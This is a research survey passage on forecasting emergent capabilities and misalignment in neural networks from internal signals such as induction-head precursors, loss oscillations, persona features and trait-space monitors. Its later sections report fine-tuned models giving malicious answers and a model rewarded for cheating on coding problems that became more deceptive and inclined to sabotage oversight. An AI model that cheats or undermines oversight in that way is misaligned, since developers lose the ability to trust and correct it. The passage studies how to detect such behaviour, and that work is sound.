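Experiments with artificial data suggest why the timing is so irregular. In one task, the network reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. This is the sparse parity problem again, with a different trio to discover for each output. The loss stayed flat and then fell in jumps, one each time the network learned the trio for an output. The order varied between seeds. When the researchers biased the network's attention toward the right positions from the start, the long plateaus disappeared.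 They suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why networks with more heads learned better. In the jump they examined closely, two heads narrowed their attention just as the loss fell, so that change gave no advance warning either.

### Forecasting one run at a time

Even when the time at which a capability emerges varies between seeds, it may be possible to predict that time during a training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern from the prompt. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an invented language, varying only the seed. They learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

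An induction circuit needs a first-layer attention head that attends to the previous token, and Howe used this head as the internal signal. Howe's rule raised an alarm when a score for this attention pattern reached 0.10. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, and runs with earlier alarms learned induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means an identical order). Hoogland and colleagues also saw the previous-token pattern appear before induction in their language model.

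A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to do as well as possible, ranked the runs equally well but fired only 50 steps before the jump, and in at least one run it fired afterwards. Rank correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of early warning, because a rule that detects the jump only as it happens will rank the runs perfectly. The small early gains in copying before the jump were unrelated to its timing.

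Howe measured the usual delay in 15 of the runs and used it to predict a 300-step window for each of the other 15, all of which fell inside their windows. For comparison, before training began, someone who knew only the settings and the results of earlier runs could have predicted a window of about 1,750 steps. The internal signal narrowed the window considerably, but only for about the last 15% of the wait.

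To measure false alarms, Howe ran training runs in which induction could not form, either by removing all repetition from the data or by using a one-layer network. Howe also designed a "trap" language in which looking at the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so the precursor should form whether or not induction can.

| Blocked runs | Number | Alarms from the attention signal | Alarms when early copying gains are also required |
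|---|---|---|---|
| Original language, no repetition | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Original language, one layer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap language | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the trap language, the attention signal alone was useless for forecasting. Requiring a partial gain in copying at the same checkpoint removed the false alarms, and in the ten runs that could learn induction, the combined rule gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. The best forecaster therefore used both internal and behavioral evidence. But these counts are small, and even if the true false-alarm rate were 25%, ten blocked runs would produce no alarms about one time in 18.

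The original rule, with its 975-step delay fixed in advance, passed two tests on new settings. Induction appeared within the predicted window in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different invented language. The rule would have failed when the learning rate or the batch size was halved, because either change more than doubled the delay. Howe then noticed that across 80 runs the alarm came about 84% of the way to induction, and proposed that induction arrives at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In five new runs at another learning rate, induction always fell within the proposed range.

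Howe's results on grokking are less encouraging. On handwritten digits, a rule that combined several measures predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps in advance on held-out seeds, but this lead collapsed on runs where Howe had intervened on the weights or the representation. A probe for the representation's content kept its lead on those runs. Another signal, which needed no labels, had a lead of 34,200 steps but responded mostly to the intervention itself.

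In the arithmetic tasks, some runs had a complete internal structure but never generalized, which shows that a complete representation does not guarantee competence. These blocked runs gave a stronger signal of progress than successful runs did before they succeeded, so no rule could keep false alarms to 5%.

Howe's study is a single-author preprint about one capability in small networks. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before each test but did not use an outside registry. The signal meets the first requirement only because earlier researchers had worked out how induction circuits form.

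Larger public models show the same order, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead precisely. In OLMo-2, the attention signal was present and the ability absent at 1 billion training tokens. The ability was present at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe used. All five Pythia models that Howe checked jumped at the step 1,000 checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint is at step 512, so the timing of the jump could differ between models by hundreds of steps without being detected.

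### Cheaper forecasts from the loss curve

An internal measure is worth its cost only if it beats signals that need no access to the network's activity. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for such a signal in the training loss. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and on combining permutations, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy of the oscillations that remained:

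$$m_0 = \int L(t)^2\,dt$$

Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the pattern of this early energy resembled that of accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. In one run, the network memorized the training examples within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would come about 6,600 steps before generalization.

The main text supports the match by comparing the two grids, but it sets no threshold that would turn the energy into a yes-or-no forecast whose errors could be counted. The comparison also runs across training settings. Networks generalized best with small learning rates and small weight decay, so a developer, who already knows these settings, could have made much the same prediction without looking at the loss. Large learning rates are an obvious source of false alarms because they increased the oscillations without causing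 grokking.

Notsawo and colleagues estimated how long generalization usually takes for a given amount of training data and stopped a run if it hadn't generalized 1,000 steps after that. Some of the runs they counted as failures might have succeeded later. Howe treats runs like these separately from runs in which the capability cannot form, since an alarm on a run that was stopped early may be correct.

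### Predicting larger models by fine-tuning smaller ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked how much better a future model must be before it starts to succeed at a task on which every current model scores at chance. They measured model quality by pretraining loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text.

They found that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning examples move the starting point to weaker models still. They described accuracy as flat until the loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and as a rising line after that:

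$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\,0) + B \qquad\qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting $D$ to the number of examples in a prompt gives a forecast for a model that sees only those few examples. With invented values of $k = 0.02$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $C = 1.7$, the threshold would be a loss of 2.01 with 500 examples, 1.85 with 50 and 1.74 with five. Researchers would observe the first two thresholds in weak models and extrapolate to the third.

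They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested the forecast on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ability to do the four tasks was already known to appear at those sizes. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how early in training the forecast still worked.

| Task | How much more training computation the first successful model used |
|---|---|
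| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as correct if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. That margin is fairly wide. In a separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, a difference of 0.15 corresponded to growing from 70 billion weights to about 325 billion. Nobody has been able to check that forecast against a larger model of the same series. The best estimates on the four main tasks were often much closer than 0.1, but predictions from earlier checkpoints sometimes failed, and on GSM8K one failure fell between two successes.

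Snell and colleagues chose tasks that larger models were known to learn, so their results include no case where the capability never emerged. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability or speeds up the formation of a new one. The difference may not matter for forecasting what a larger model will do, but it matters for whether representations precede competence, because the weaker model already had what it needed only if the capability was hidden.

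### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The clearest case of an internal signal rising while behavioral tests show nothing concerns a disposition rather than a capability. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied this in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The method of warning is the same as for a capability, although their internal signal is not a world representation, since it doesn't encode the state of an environment, and the outcome is harmful conduct instead of success at a task.

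They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had increased, and added or subtracted each one while the model wrote. Ten features strongly increased misalignment when added and strongly reduced it when subtracted. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity separated all the misaligned models in their main comparison from all the aligned ones.

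The researchers then varied the dose of bad data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of bad examples at which the toxic persona feature had clearly risen | Share that was enough for misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

Models trained on 5% bad data still had a misalignment score of 0%. The feature appeared at a lower dose of bad data than misalignment did, but this doesn't show that it appeared earlier in training, because each dose is a separate model measured at the end of its training. As a forecast about the 5% models, the feature was a false alarm, unless they misbehave too rarely for the test to catch. It did correctly indicate that more of the same data would cause misalignment.

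Another model from the same study supports the idea that the main misalignment test can miss some misalignment. After the model was rewarded in training for cheating on coding problems, its toxic persona feature was more active, yet it scored 0% on that test. On other tests, it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight than before.

The researchers selected the features partly in hindsight, looking for ones that explained misalignment they had already found. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that test for misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to decide which of the 100 were alarming.

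Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features similar to GPT-4o's in four openly available models. Misalignment training strengthened these features, which included ones related to deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

### When an accurate monitor gives no lead

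In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar signal during training. Before fine-tuning, they found directions in each model's activity for seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. They then trained a predictor on four fine-tuning datasets to estimate the misalignment rate from those seven measurements, and tested it on three other datasets.

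A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones, about 2% in each case. A predictor based on the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. A predictor based on a single "evil persona" direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

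Even so, the monitor gave almost no advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a way to decide, using few resources, when to run full behavioral tests. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which suggests slight predictive ability, but five checkpoints are too few to rely on.

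This result is consistent with the dose experiment. The persona feature may respond to amounts of bad data too small to change the model's answers, while in a run with enough bad data, the feature and the answers change within a few steps of each other.

### How developers could use these signals

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose combining persona features with other methods as an early-warning system, and using the features to audit training data. They explain that their own case was easier than most because they already knew the behavior, could bring it out with a standard set of prompts, and compared a model with itself before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. They leave open whether the approach can find a problem before it shows in behavior.

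Howe argues that forecasting capabilities is hard for a different reason, because a developer usually trains a large model only once. The developer therefore has no set of runs for learning the normal delay between the internal change and the capability, and no failed run for measuring false alarms. Howe proposes making failed runs on purpose, by removing the data that a capability depends on or by using an architecture that can't support it. For most capabilities that worry developers, nobody yet knows which internal change to watch.

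Developers would probably have to calibrate such a monitor on smaller models or shorter runs and then transfer it. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Howe's fixed delay did not hold when the learning rate changed, though a ratio still held. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their main predictor without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on that model's own fine-tuning runs reduced the miss rate to 16%, but doing so required producing and testing misaligned versions of the model first.
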